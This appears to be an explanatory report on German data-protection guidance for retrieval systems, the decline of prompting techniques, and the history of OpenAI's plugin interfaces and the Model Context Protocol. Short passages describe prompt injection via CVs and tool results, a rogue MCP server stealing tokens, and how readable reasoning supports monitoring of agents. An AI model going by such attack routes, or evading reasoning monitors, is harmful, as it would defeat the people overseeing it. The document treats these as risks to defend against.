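People also have rights to see, correct and erase their data. The DSK says that how to exercise these rights against models is largely unsolved. In a separate resolution, it asked EU legislators to look for a workable solution for cases where complying could mean retraining an entire model. However, the DSK considers the rights generally achievable for prompts, answers, documents and the vector database. The rights are relevant to vectors because, as BayLfD explains, vectors usually remain personal data,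 since a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about.

### A personnel-file assistant without an index

Suppose a logistics company gives its personnel department an assistant that searches employees' files with grep. A manager asks whose forklift licence expires before March. The model searches for *Staplerschein*, the everyday German word for the licence, opens eleven files that look relevant and lists four names. The assistant has no embedding model or vector database, so it falls outside the DSK's definition, but the GDPR still applies because the files contain salaries, warnings and sick notes.

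| Advice or finding in the guidance | Does it apply to this assistant? |
|---|---|
| Keep the documents correct and up to date | Yes, and a correction takes effect at the next search |
| Make coherent chunks and use an embedding model trained on German | No |
| Record the sources behind an answer | Yes, including every search and every opened file |
| Restrict access to the vector database by role | The duty remains, but the restriction moves to the files and the search tool |
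| Limit what goes into the vector database | The duty remains, but the company must limit what the model opens |
| Find a legal basis for creating and storing embeddings | Not for embeddings, but searching and reading the files still need one |
| Delete a person's entries from the vector database | No, but the duty to erase covers files, logs and any stored memory |
| Use a smaller model, since it only supplies the language | Doubtful, because the model now also plans the search |
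| An unlawfully trained model stays unlawfully trained | Yes, unchanged |

Minimisation needs the most new thinking. In the DSK's design, someone chooses the documents beforehand and the software passes a few chunks to the model. The assistant opened eleven complete files to read eleven dates, so the model also received several people's sick notes. Choosing the documents more carefully would not help much, since the department needs all of these files for some purpose. The company could instead keep licences in a separate folder, or give the model a tool that returns only the licence page.

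The guidance on access control is easier to transfer. If the assistant searches through a single technical account that can read everything, anyone who may use the assistant can find out a colleague's salary. The DSK's solution of role-based access is still correct, but the company has to apply it to the account that performs the search.

The DSK recommended a German embedding model because a model poorly matched to the language would retrieve less relevant chunks. That advice no longer applies when a system searches with grep instead of embeddings, but the problem of missing relevant text remains. Grep misses paraphrases, so it would skip a file that uses only the formal term *Flurförderzeug* (industrial truck) and leave the manager with an incomplete list.

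The assistant also creates risks that the guidance hardly covers. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warns that each call an agent makes to an outside service or database in effect exports some data, and that even the controller may not notice. For instance, if the assistant checks a licence on a training provider's website, it may send the employee's name there.

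The GDPR still applies to such risks. Datenschutz PRAXIS's *Leseprobe September 26* (2026) explains that Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk and the state of the art, and that companies must reassess them when attacks change. For example, a company would have to guard against prompt injections in applicants' CVs.

### Why write about one technique at all

The best defence of the guidance is that people needed advice on the systems they were installing. A small town's data protection officer knows that personal data must be accurate, but may not know that a vector database can have access roles or that the vectors themselves may count as personal data. BayLfD warns that Word and PDF files regularly carry their authors' names in hidden metadata, so a collection with no personal data in its text may still contain some. A general principle would be unlikely to make anyone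 check for this. The DSK is also not alone in writing about a single technique, since the EDPB has adopted final guidelines on blockchain.

For companies that still run vector indexes, the advice is as good as it was in 2025. The narrow definition avoids applying advice about vectors to systems that have none, but it leaves everyone else to work out which parts still apply. The DSK made this fairly easy by arranging its findings by legal principle rather than by component. It could have made it easier by stating each duty first and presenting the vector database as one example of how to meet it.

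### What regulators have published since

This defence is stronger if the authorities keep their advice current, but at the end of November 2026 the DSK's list of guidance papers still showed the October 2025 version of this paper and contained nothing specifically on agents. The DSK has updated other guidance. In January 2026 it issued a second version of its advice on what landlords may ask prospective tenants, two years after the first, and in September it supplemented its video surveillance guidance with a paper on gyms. It tells companies using RAG to keep their technical and organisational measures up to date at all times.

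The DSK can also act early. In June 2026 it adopted a position paper on the radar function planned for 6G mobile networks, which may be able to detect people through walls. The DSK's *111. Datenschutzkonferenz in Stuttgart* (2026) gives 2030 as the planned start. Engineers are still writing the 6G standard, so regulators know years ahead what is coming and when they can influence it, whereas they had no such timetable for Anthropic's switch to agentic search.

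The EDPB has concentrated on training. The DSK (2026) listed the board's planned work in the minutes of its March meeting, including work on generative AI and data scraping and on how the AI Act interacts with the GDPR, but nothing on agents. In July, the board adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation, which deal with collecting data to train models. In June, the latest entries on the board's document page, *Artificial intelligence*, included no guidance on agents or RAG.

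National authorities were quicker. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), in February, four months after the German paper. Pliauškaitė, in *A February in the lives of European privacy regulators*, calls the AEPD the first European data protection authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The British regulator had published a shorter treatment in January. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD relates GDPR duties to common characteristics of agents, such as autonomy, planning and memory. That should last longer than a list of components, since a developer can replace an agent's database without making it less autonomous. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation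 separate from the EU, drafted privacy guidelines covering chatbot memory and agents. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reported in September that it planned to adopt them in November.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, acted without first issuing guidance. Several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, the commission announced that the companies had dropped these plans after it told them that such training breaks the GDPR, which the EU passed in 2016. It had raised its concerns with them only in the preceding weeks. The companies' commitments cover training, and the commission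 is still examining other uses of personal data by agents.

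## Structured prompting and what replaced it

The German guidance advises companies to instruct a model, in the prompt, to answer only from the retrieved documents. Structured prompting means wording or formatting a prompt by a fixed method. By 2024 there were more than 200 such techniques, according to The Prompt Report, a survey of 1,500 papers described in Marketing AI Institute's *New Research Reveals the Art and Science of AI Prompting*. Some of the best-known techniques have since been built into the models' training or into ordinary software, and others turned out to make little difference.

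### One question, five prompts

Suppose the office assistant has to find the notice deadline for ending a warehouse lease that requires 60 days' notice before 31 March 2027. Counting back 31 days from 31 March gives 28 February, another 28 gives 31 January, and one more gives 30 January. Treating 60 days as two months gives 31 January, which is a day late.

A developer could send the model just the clause and the question, or could add one of these:

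| Method | What the developer adds |
|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | "Forty days before 30 June is 21 May." |
| Worked examples | "Forty days before 30 June: 30 days back is 31 May, and 10 more is 21 May." |
| Step-by-step instruction | "Let's think step by step." |
| Role prompt | "You are an experienced property lawyer." |
| Tagged template | `<lease>` and `</lease>` around the clause, `<question>` and `</question>` around the question |

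Researchers use the term "chain-of-thought prompting" for both worked examples and the step-by-step instruction, because both get the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Writing out the reasoning can help because a model produces each token with one run through a fixed number of layers. To answer the lease question at once, it has to finish all the subtraction before it writes the answer. If it first writes "28 February", later runs can start from that date because it is in the context window. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending the model's computation beyond its layers.

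Developers write role prompts hoping the model will imitate an expert. When a prompt contains a lease and a question about it, tags show the model where the lease ends and the question begins.

### The results of 2022

The idea of writing out steps slightly predates the prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to 2021 work on "scratchpads". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a prompt with eight worked examples could get a model to write out its steps without extra training. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step".

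| Model and test | Chain-of-thought method | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM, GSM8K | Eight worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002, GSM8K | One sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | One sentence | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| text-davinci-002, CommonsenseQA | One sentence | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The test in the last row covers everyday knowledge and requires little reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* cites a later analysis of 20 benchmarks that found the same pattern, with large gains mainly on tasks that need several steps.

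Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. When models wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra computation but no intermediate results, accuracy was about the same as without the method. It was also about the same when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. So the steps had to contain something useful and come before the answer. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, and it made most models under 10 billion worse.

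Writing the examples took some skill. On a task about tracking coin flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one person's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

### Reasoning moves into training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. In such training, the model attempts many problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to good answers more likely. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) presents o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick.

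OpenAI then reversed its advice to developers. The Decoder reports that the company told users to avoid the phrase "think step by step" with its reasoning models, which were already trained to reason that way. VentureBeat reports similar advice for o1, and a warning that instructions and examples could sometimes make results worse. But OpenAI still recommended tags to separate the parts of a long prompt. This makes sense because training can improve a model's arithmetic without showing it which part of a particular prompt is the lease.

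### What the old prompts are still worth

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School began testing popular prompting advice in 2025. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 100 times with each version of the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 63 percentage points between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer". Accuracy was higher with the polite wording on some questions and with the order on others, and the difference over the whole set was negligible. Removing a line that called the model "a very intelligent assistant" also had no noticeable effect on average.

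Telling the models how to format the answer did matter. Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1 points. The share they got right more than half the time barely changed, so the instruction mainly made the models more consistent.

The second Wharton report, from June 2025, was about the falling value of chain-of-thought prompts. The team used the same 198 questions, with 25 attempts at each, and compared asking models to think step by step with asking them to answer directly. Among models without built-in reasoning, thinking step by step raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash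 lost 3.3. Responses took 35% to 600% longer for the models without built-in reasoning and 20% to 80% longer for the reasoning models. A gain of 3 points may justify the extra time in a hospital, but probably not in a shop's chatbot.

Later reports in the series found that threats and promises of tips made no reliable difference and that expert roles generally did not improve accuracy on factual questions. A role can still change the tone of an answer, which these tests did not measure.

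Research in 2026 has mostly agreed. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times for each of several prompt tones. Its average accuracy was 88.7% for polite prompts, 88.5% for very polite ones and 88.6% for sycophantic ones.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, solved 83.8% of the problems when given only the question, but at most 74.2% when also given worked examples written by people. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the examples' style and format interfered with the model's mathematics. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Mathstral's score only slightly, to 86.1%, but raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model,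 from 67.3% to 81.4%. A company that still runs an older general-purpose model may therefore have good reason to keep its older prompts.

All these comparisons depend on getting the model to answer without reasoning, which has become difficult. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open models still gave long answers to a third of the GSM8K problems when strictly instructed to show no working. The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by starting the model's reply with the opening of an answer, such as the start of the box that holds the final number, and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

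For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, run with its reasoning mode off, the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on the baseline. On competition mathematics, the technique raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the result, and by 16.0 points compared with its forced answers. When asked for only the result, the model had still given long answers to 79% of the questions. The Wharton figures may understate the value of reasoning for the same reason, if the models there sometimes ignored the request for a direct answer.

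Written reasoning is therefore still valuable, and the prompt has lost its value mainly because models now reason without it. This fits the idea that techniques disappear once models outgrow a limit better than the move away from vector indexes did. Vendors now also make part of the decision about whether a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

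### How software enforces a format

Developers used to end prompts with instructions such as "Reply only in valid JSON". JSON is a common text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. If the model added "Here is your JSON:" before the data, the program reading the answer could crash. Structured output prevents this by forcing the answer to follow a schema, a format the developer declares in advance.

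The usual method is constrained decoding, which acts when software picks the next token. Suppose the schema allows only an object with one field, `notice_days`, which must be a whole number.

1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into rules about which characters can follow which.
2. The model runs as usual and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
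4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.
5. It adds the token to the text, updates its place in the rules and repeats the process until the object is complete.

Suppose the answer so far is `{"notice_days":` and the model gives "60" a probability of 0.5, "sixty" 0.3, "90" 0.1 and "about" 0.1. The software rules out "sixty" and "about" because neither can begin a number in JSON. The other two probabilities add up to 0.6, so "60" now has a probability of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and "90" has 0.17.

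The wrong answer, 90, fits the schema as well as the right one does. Constrained decoding can also cause errors. If the lease contains no notice period, the model still has to write a number unless the developer allowed an empty value. A schema that holds only the answer leaves no room for reasoning, so developers often let the model reason first or put a reasoning field before the answer.

OpenAI introduced a JSON mode in November 2023, which produced valid JSON but could not guarantee that it matched a particular schema. Structured Outputs, released in August 2024, added that guarantee. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the new version of GPT-4o scored 93% with training alone and 100% when constrained decoding was added. The guarantee also helps software that reads tool calls.

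This matters for anyone who makes rules about AI output. Suppose a law requires every automated benefits decision to include a deadline for appeal. If an authority only asks for the deadline in a prompt, the model may leave it out. With a schema, the authority can ensure that every completed decision has a date in the deadline field, and an inspector can check the schema in a minute, though somebody still has to check that the date is right.

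### Context engineering and instruction files

In 2025 many developers began to call their work context engineering. The term covers everything in the model's context window at each step, including search results, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and notes from earlier steps. For the lease question, the wording of the request hardly matters if the window contains last year's lease instead of this year's. A developer also has to decide what to remove when a long task fills the window, and whether a summary of the removed text is enough.

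The standing instructions have largely moved into files that an agent's scaffold loads automatically. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and many other coding agents read AGENTS.md. A company might write in such a file that notice periods run in calendar days, or that the assistant must show every email to an employee before sending it. Programmers usually keep these files with their code, in a system that records who changed what and when. An auditor can learn much more from that record than from prompts that employees typed from memory. But a model can fail to follow its instruction file, so a developer who needs the approval step should build it into the scaffold.

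Old instructions may also need revising when a new model is released. OpenAI's *Model guidance* tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family to tune for, not as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to begin with a fresh baseline. An official who approved instructions for one model would have to review them again for the next.

The vocabulary changes even faster than the work. *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* (Stetskov, 2026) traces the term "loop engineering", which means writing programs that prompt an agent repeatedly. In early June 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted Claude and that his job was to write loops. Business Insider used the term in a headline later that month, and online courses on it appeared by August. Somebody still has to write what the loop sends to the model, so rules for loops would cover much the same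 thing as rules for prompts.

### The rise and spread of the prompt engineer

In early 2023 Anthropic advertised for a prompt engineer at up to $335,000 a year, and the press treated the job as a new profession. Stetskov reports that more than 740,000 people have enrolled in one university's online prompt engineering course. On the job site Indeed, searches for the title rose from about 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30 by 2025. These figures measure job seekers' interest, though, and companies may never have hired many people under that title.

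Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) reports that the job title "prompt engineer" still appears in a survey of AI jobs by Silkhom, a French recruitment firm. This somewhat surprised the magazine, which had thought the job was gone and deserved to be, because it saw prompting as a skill that people had presented as a profession.

People who think the skill spread rather than vanished would agree with that last part. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early years of personal computers, a skill that determined how much people got out of the tool. Spreadsheet engineering did not become a large profession, but accountants who could not use spreadsheets were soon in trouble. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) lists "Everybody now needs to AI" among the main findings of his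 November report.

Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026) reports figures from Workday, a maker of personnel software, showing that demand for basic AI skills in job adverts fell by 25% within months, while demand for people who can really work with AI rose sharply. Together, these changes suggest that employers now take prompting for granted, though the fall alone could also mean that they no longer care about it. Hitchcock (2026), in *Why context engineering is AI's next hiring challenge*, argues that context engineering is now the real gap. He runs a database company and may have a commercial interest in this claim, because context engineering tends to need databases.

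Software also took over some of the prompt writing. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) cites findings that prompts written by software can match, and sometimes beat, those written by people.

### Visible reasoning becomes a safety measure

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that another advantage of chain-of-thought prompting was that the written steps gave "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they warned that nobody could fully explain the computation behind an answer. At first, the steps were mostly useful for debugging. If the assistant answers 31 January, its steps may show that it counted two months instead of sixty days.

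With agents, the same text became important for safety, because someone who reads an agent's plan may be able to stop the agent before it acts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say it is common practice to have a second language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Their December study for the UK AI Security Institute finds that visible reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

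Overseers had no guarantee that models would keep writing out their reasoning in readable text. Developers got models to do this because it raised accuracy, and readability was a by-product. Each written step also takes time and money, so a developer who found a way to get the same accuracy with less writing would have a strong commercial reason to use it. Overseers who depend on the text therefore depend on a technique that other people maintain for other purposes.

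The move from prompting to training also changed who has the text of the model's reasoning. When a company prompted a model to think step by step in 2023, the reasoning was part of the ordinary output, and the company could store all of it. With o1, OpenAI hid the reasoning tokens, as Willison noted in his account of the release. OpenAI kept the full reasoning and showed ChatGPT users a summary.

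A 2023 rule requiring companies to keep a complete record of their AI system's reasoning would have looked sensible and cost little. A company that switched to o1 in 2024 could not have complied, because OpenAI did not give customers the model's full reasoning. A requirement to record what the system does, and to be able to stop it, would have been easier to meet, since every email or file request still passes through the company's own scaffold.

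## Connecting models to tools, from ChatGPT plugins to the Model Context Protocol

A tool call works only if the program that runs the model and the program that runs the tool agree on a format. In 2023 OpenAI opened two such interfaces to outside developers, and it has since closed both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is open to everyone, so no single company can shut it down. Its maintainers have still published five versions in less than two years, and the latest changed how every message is sent.

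### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023 so that ChatGPT could use services such as Expedia and Kayak. According to OpenAI's launch post, a company offering a plugin needed an API through which other programs could use its service. The company described the API in the standard OpenAPI format and added a small file with the plugin's name and purpose. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT put the description into the model's context window so the model could write calls to the API.

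In the launch post, OpenAI also predicted that open standards would emerge for such interfaces, and it was already working on an early attempt at one. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent emails.

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, and removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Zeff reports in *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* that the company emailed plugin developers just before Christmas and asked them to turn their plugins into GPTs. OpenAI's head of developer relations assured one angry developer that plugins weren't going away yet, according to Gizmodo. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, states that users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing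 ones only until 9 April.

Developers therefore had about three months after the email. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's assurance that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. Developers could keep their API and its description, but they still had to build a GPT around them and persuade users to switch.

### The Assistants API

The Assistants API, launched in November 2023, kept more of a developer's system on OpenAI's servers. An "assistant" stored the choice of model, the instructions and the tools. A "thread" stored a conversation, and a "run" applied an assistant to a thread.

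OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to close this interface. Its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, gave a target date in the first half of 2026. OpenAI gave formal notice in August 2025 with *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), which set the shutdown for 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the interface closed that day. A year's formal notice after five months of informal warning is generous for this industry, but developers still had considerable rebuilding to do.

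| Old object | Replacement | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Prompt | Recreate it in OpenAI's web dashboard |
| Thread | Conversation | Write code to copy old messages across |
| Run | Response | Rewrite the calls and manage the tool-call loop |
| Run step | Item | Adapt any code that reads the steps |

One developer objected on the forum that his application created assistants automatically, whereas developers could create prompts only by hand in the dashboard. Threads were a bigger problem. OpenAI had promised a migration guide that would let developers preserve all their data, but the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* ruled out an automated tool for moving threads. The call that fetched a thread's messages has not worked since the shutdown, so a company legally required to keep its customer conversations needed its own copy by 26 August.

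Developers who had followed all of OpenAI's recommendations then had to migrate again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on 3 June 2026, twelve weeks before the Assistants API closed, the company announced the end of reusable prompts. It scheduled their shutdown for 30 November, 96 days after that of the assistants they replaced, and told developers to move the text into their own code. A developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* saw an advantage in this, since OpenAI would have nothing hosted left to deprecate. For anyone who had built on the first version of the Assistants API, this was the third migration in two years, after a forced upgrade in December 2024 and the move off assistants.

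Both closures fit the idea that when one vendor controls an interface, it changes abruptly and by announcement. They also suggest that a duty to give a year's notice and let customers export their data would have outlasted the technology, since it would have applied to plugins, threads and prompts alike. A regulator could have enforced it against one company without knowing how any of these features worked.

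### Sixty implementations instead of five hundred connectors

If every AI application has its own format for connecting to services, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. Connecting 10 applications to 50 services would then take 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With one shared format, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would take 50 more connectors without the shared format, but only one more implementation with it.

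The benefit of a standard depends on how many applications and services it connects. A single application with five services needs five private connectors but six implementations of a standard. The figure of 500 is a maximum, because few applications need every service. Developers who share a standard also still have to test the combinations. Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (2026) compares MCP to a cable that fits any assistant and any tool. The comparison is roughly right, except that MCP changes every few months.

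Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, developed MCP, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Agnost AI traces its design to the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same multiplication problem for code editors and programming languages.

### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the office assistant in the earlier haulage example. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a search of the company's files. The host creates a separate component, called an MCP client, to handle its connection to each server. An assistant connected to a file server and an email server therefore contains two clients.

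A server can run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the host (the "stdio" transport), or it can run on a remote machine and communicate over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Besides tools, it can offer resources, such as a database's structure, and prompts, which are reusable templates.

The office assistant might search for the haulage contract with the messages below. They use JSON-RPC, a simple convention for requests and answers, and omit version fields.

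1. The client sends a `tools/list` request to the file server.
2. The server returns a description of each tool, including a schema for its inputs:

```json
{"name": "search_files",
 "description": "Search company contracts by keyword",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["query"]}}
```

3. The host adds this description to the model's context window along with the employee's request.
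4. The model writes a tool call. The host recognises it, works out which server offers the tool, and has the right client send this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_files",
   "arguments": {"query": "haulage"}}}
```

5. The server runs the search and returns the result under the same number, so that the client can match it to the request:

```json
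{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
   "text": "Haulage contract: 90 days' notice before 31 March 2027"}]}}
```

6. The host puts the text into the context window and runs the model again.

Every call goes through the host, so the host is a natural place to keep a log or ask for approval. The server receives the arguments of the call but not the conversation, except for any parts the model copies into the arguments.

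### The first four revisions

MCP identifies each specification revision by its date.

| Revision | Days since the last | Main changes | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | – | Tools, resources and prompts | No common framework |
| 2025-03-26 | 141 | New HTTP transport, batching, labels for risky tools | OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | 84 | Batching removed, questions to users added | Tokens tied to one server |
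| 2025-11-25 | 160 | Experimental long-running tasks | Simpler registration, permissions requested in stages |
| 2026-07-28 | 245 | Handshake and sessions removed | Checks on who issued a login |

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol left authorization to each developer. This mattered little for a server running on the user's own laptop, but a remote server needs a way to determine whose files it may open.

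In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025). With OAuth, the user logs in on the service's own page and the application receives a token, a string of characters that grants limited access without revealing the password. The same revision let servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and it introduced batching, which let a client send several requests in one message. Hermes MCP's *MCP Protocol Upgrade Guide* also lists a new header that carried a session number.

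The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June 2025 lists first the removal of batching, which had lasted 84 days. Speakeasy's *MCP release notes* describe the removal as a simplification. The more important change concerned stolen tokens. Suppose an assistant connects to a payroll server and also to a server that a criminal runs. The criminal's server could direct the assistant to the payroll system's login page, receive the resulting token and use it to read salaries. From June, a client had to state which server it was requesting a token for, so that the payroll server could refuse a token meant for another server. The revision also introduced elicitation, which lets a server request information or a confirmation from the user.

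The November 2025 revision changed how applications register with login services. An application usually has to register before its users can log in, and nobody can arrange this in advance for every pair of applications and servers. MCP had relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which applications register themselves. Techzine points out that this required login services to open a public registration interface. Under the new method, the application's maker publishes a short description at a web address, and that address serves as the application's identity. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November also lists consent in stages, so an assistant can get permission to read files first and ask to change them only when it has a reason to.

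### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, a client had to identify itself before it could use a remote tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate compares the old and new requests. The comparison below applies them to the file search.

| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | Client sends `initialize` with its version, name and capabilities, server replies with a session number, client confirms | No exchange needed |
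| Headers on the call | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25`, `Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3a` | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28`, `Mcp-Method: tools/call`, `Mcp-Name: search_files` |
| Content of the call | `search_files`, with the query "haulage" | The same, plus the client's version and capabilities, and normally its name |
| Which copy of the server can answer | The one that issued the session number, unless all copies share their session records | Any copy |

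The last row shows the reason for the change. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. If copy A has issued session 7f3a and the next request goes to copy B, B has no record of the session. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy or keep a shared store of sessions. Now every request contains what a server needs to process it, so operators can use ordinary web infrastructure.

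Some tasks still need information to carry over from one call to the next, such as filling a shopping basket. The server can create a basket number and return it as text, and the model includes that number in later calls. The maintainers consider this better than a hidden session because the model can see the number and use it with other tools. But the model can copy the number wrongly, or an injected instruction can supply another user's number, so the server has to check that the user is allowed to open that basket.

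The new headers may help with oversight. A company can route its assistants' requests through a gateway that blocks every call to `delete_file` by reading only the header. Servers have to reject requests in which the header and the content disagree, which prevents callers from evading the block by naming a different tool in the header.

Elicitation also had to change. A server used to send its question to the client over a connection that both sides held open. Under the new method, called Multi Round-Trip Requests, a server that needs a confirmation replies with a result marked `input_required` and a question such as "Delete 3 files?". The client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached, and any copy of the server can complete it. Servers may send such questions only while processing a client's request, so users should no longer get prompts unconnected to a request.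 In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, the database company Supabase says it could not easily support confirmations because it had been running its server without sessions. It now plans to use them before a query that would delete data.

The maintainers deprecated three features at the same time, with at least twelve months before they can remove them.

- Roots let a client tell a server which folders it should work in. Developers should now pass folders as tool inputs or set them in the server's configuration.
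- Sampling let a server use the host's model. A server's maker should now connect to a model company directly.
- Logging let a server send diagnostic messages to the client. Developers should use standard logging tools instead.

Of these changes, only the end of sampling has consequences outside engineering. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that it moves the cost of running the model onto the server. It probably also changes where data is sent. A company that has checked the privacy terms of its assistant's model vendor now has to find out which other vendors its MCP servers send text to.

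One authorization change in the July revision is meant to prevent mix-up attacks, in which a dishonest login service tricks a client application into handing over a login code that an honest one issued. Clients must now check any login service name they receive in the response before using the code. Login services are advised to include their name but not yet required to (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so for now the protection depends on their cooperation. The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, sixteen months after the first authorization framework introduced it.

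Some servers need more work to upgrade than others. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), to which Anthropic has donated MCP, expected servers that only look things up to need modest changes, and those that depend on sessions or long-running work to need a broader review. PPC Land (2026) told advertising technology firms that they would have to rebuild their agent servers.

### Has the protocol settled down?

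The gaps between revisions have lengthened since the second revision, from 84 days to 160 and then 245, as would be expected if a shared standard changes more slowly once many programs depend on it. But the longest gap ended with the largest revision, so the dates alone are a poor measure of stability. Some features were also very short-lived. Sampling gained support for tool calls in November 2025 and was on the deprecated list by July. Developers who built on November's experimental tasks feature have to migrate to a redesigned version. A message that signalled the end of certain elicitations was added in one revision and removed in the next.

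The maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. They expect anyone who builds for the July revision to be able to adopt later ones without rewriting the code that carries messages. No later revision has tested this yet.

The way an agent calls a tool has been far more stable than the rest of the Model Context Protocol. In the documentation for earlier revisions, a `tools/call` request contains the tool's name and its arguments, and the July 2026 version keeps both in the same place. A 2025 rule requiring companies to log every tool an agent used, with its inputs, would therefore need no amendment, while a rule requiring them to log each MCP session would now refer to something the protocol has abolished. Officials could have guessed this without predicting the revision, because an agent that acts through tools has to specify which tool to use and what to do with it,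 whereas sessions were only one way to organise the traffic.

### Half a billion downloads

Most developers use MCP through a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. The July release post reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main official SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the number at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

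These numbers don't measure how many people or servers use MCP, because software often installs packages automatically. A company with a single server adds about 3,000 downloads a month if its testing system reinstalls the SDK 100 times a day, but may add none if it keeps a local copy. Digital Applied's *MCP Dev Summit 2026 Readout* (2026) reports 110 million monthly downloads in April, so the figure apparently almost quadrupled in about three months. Much of that growth is more likely to have come from automated installations than from new users.

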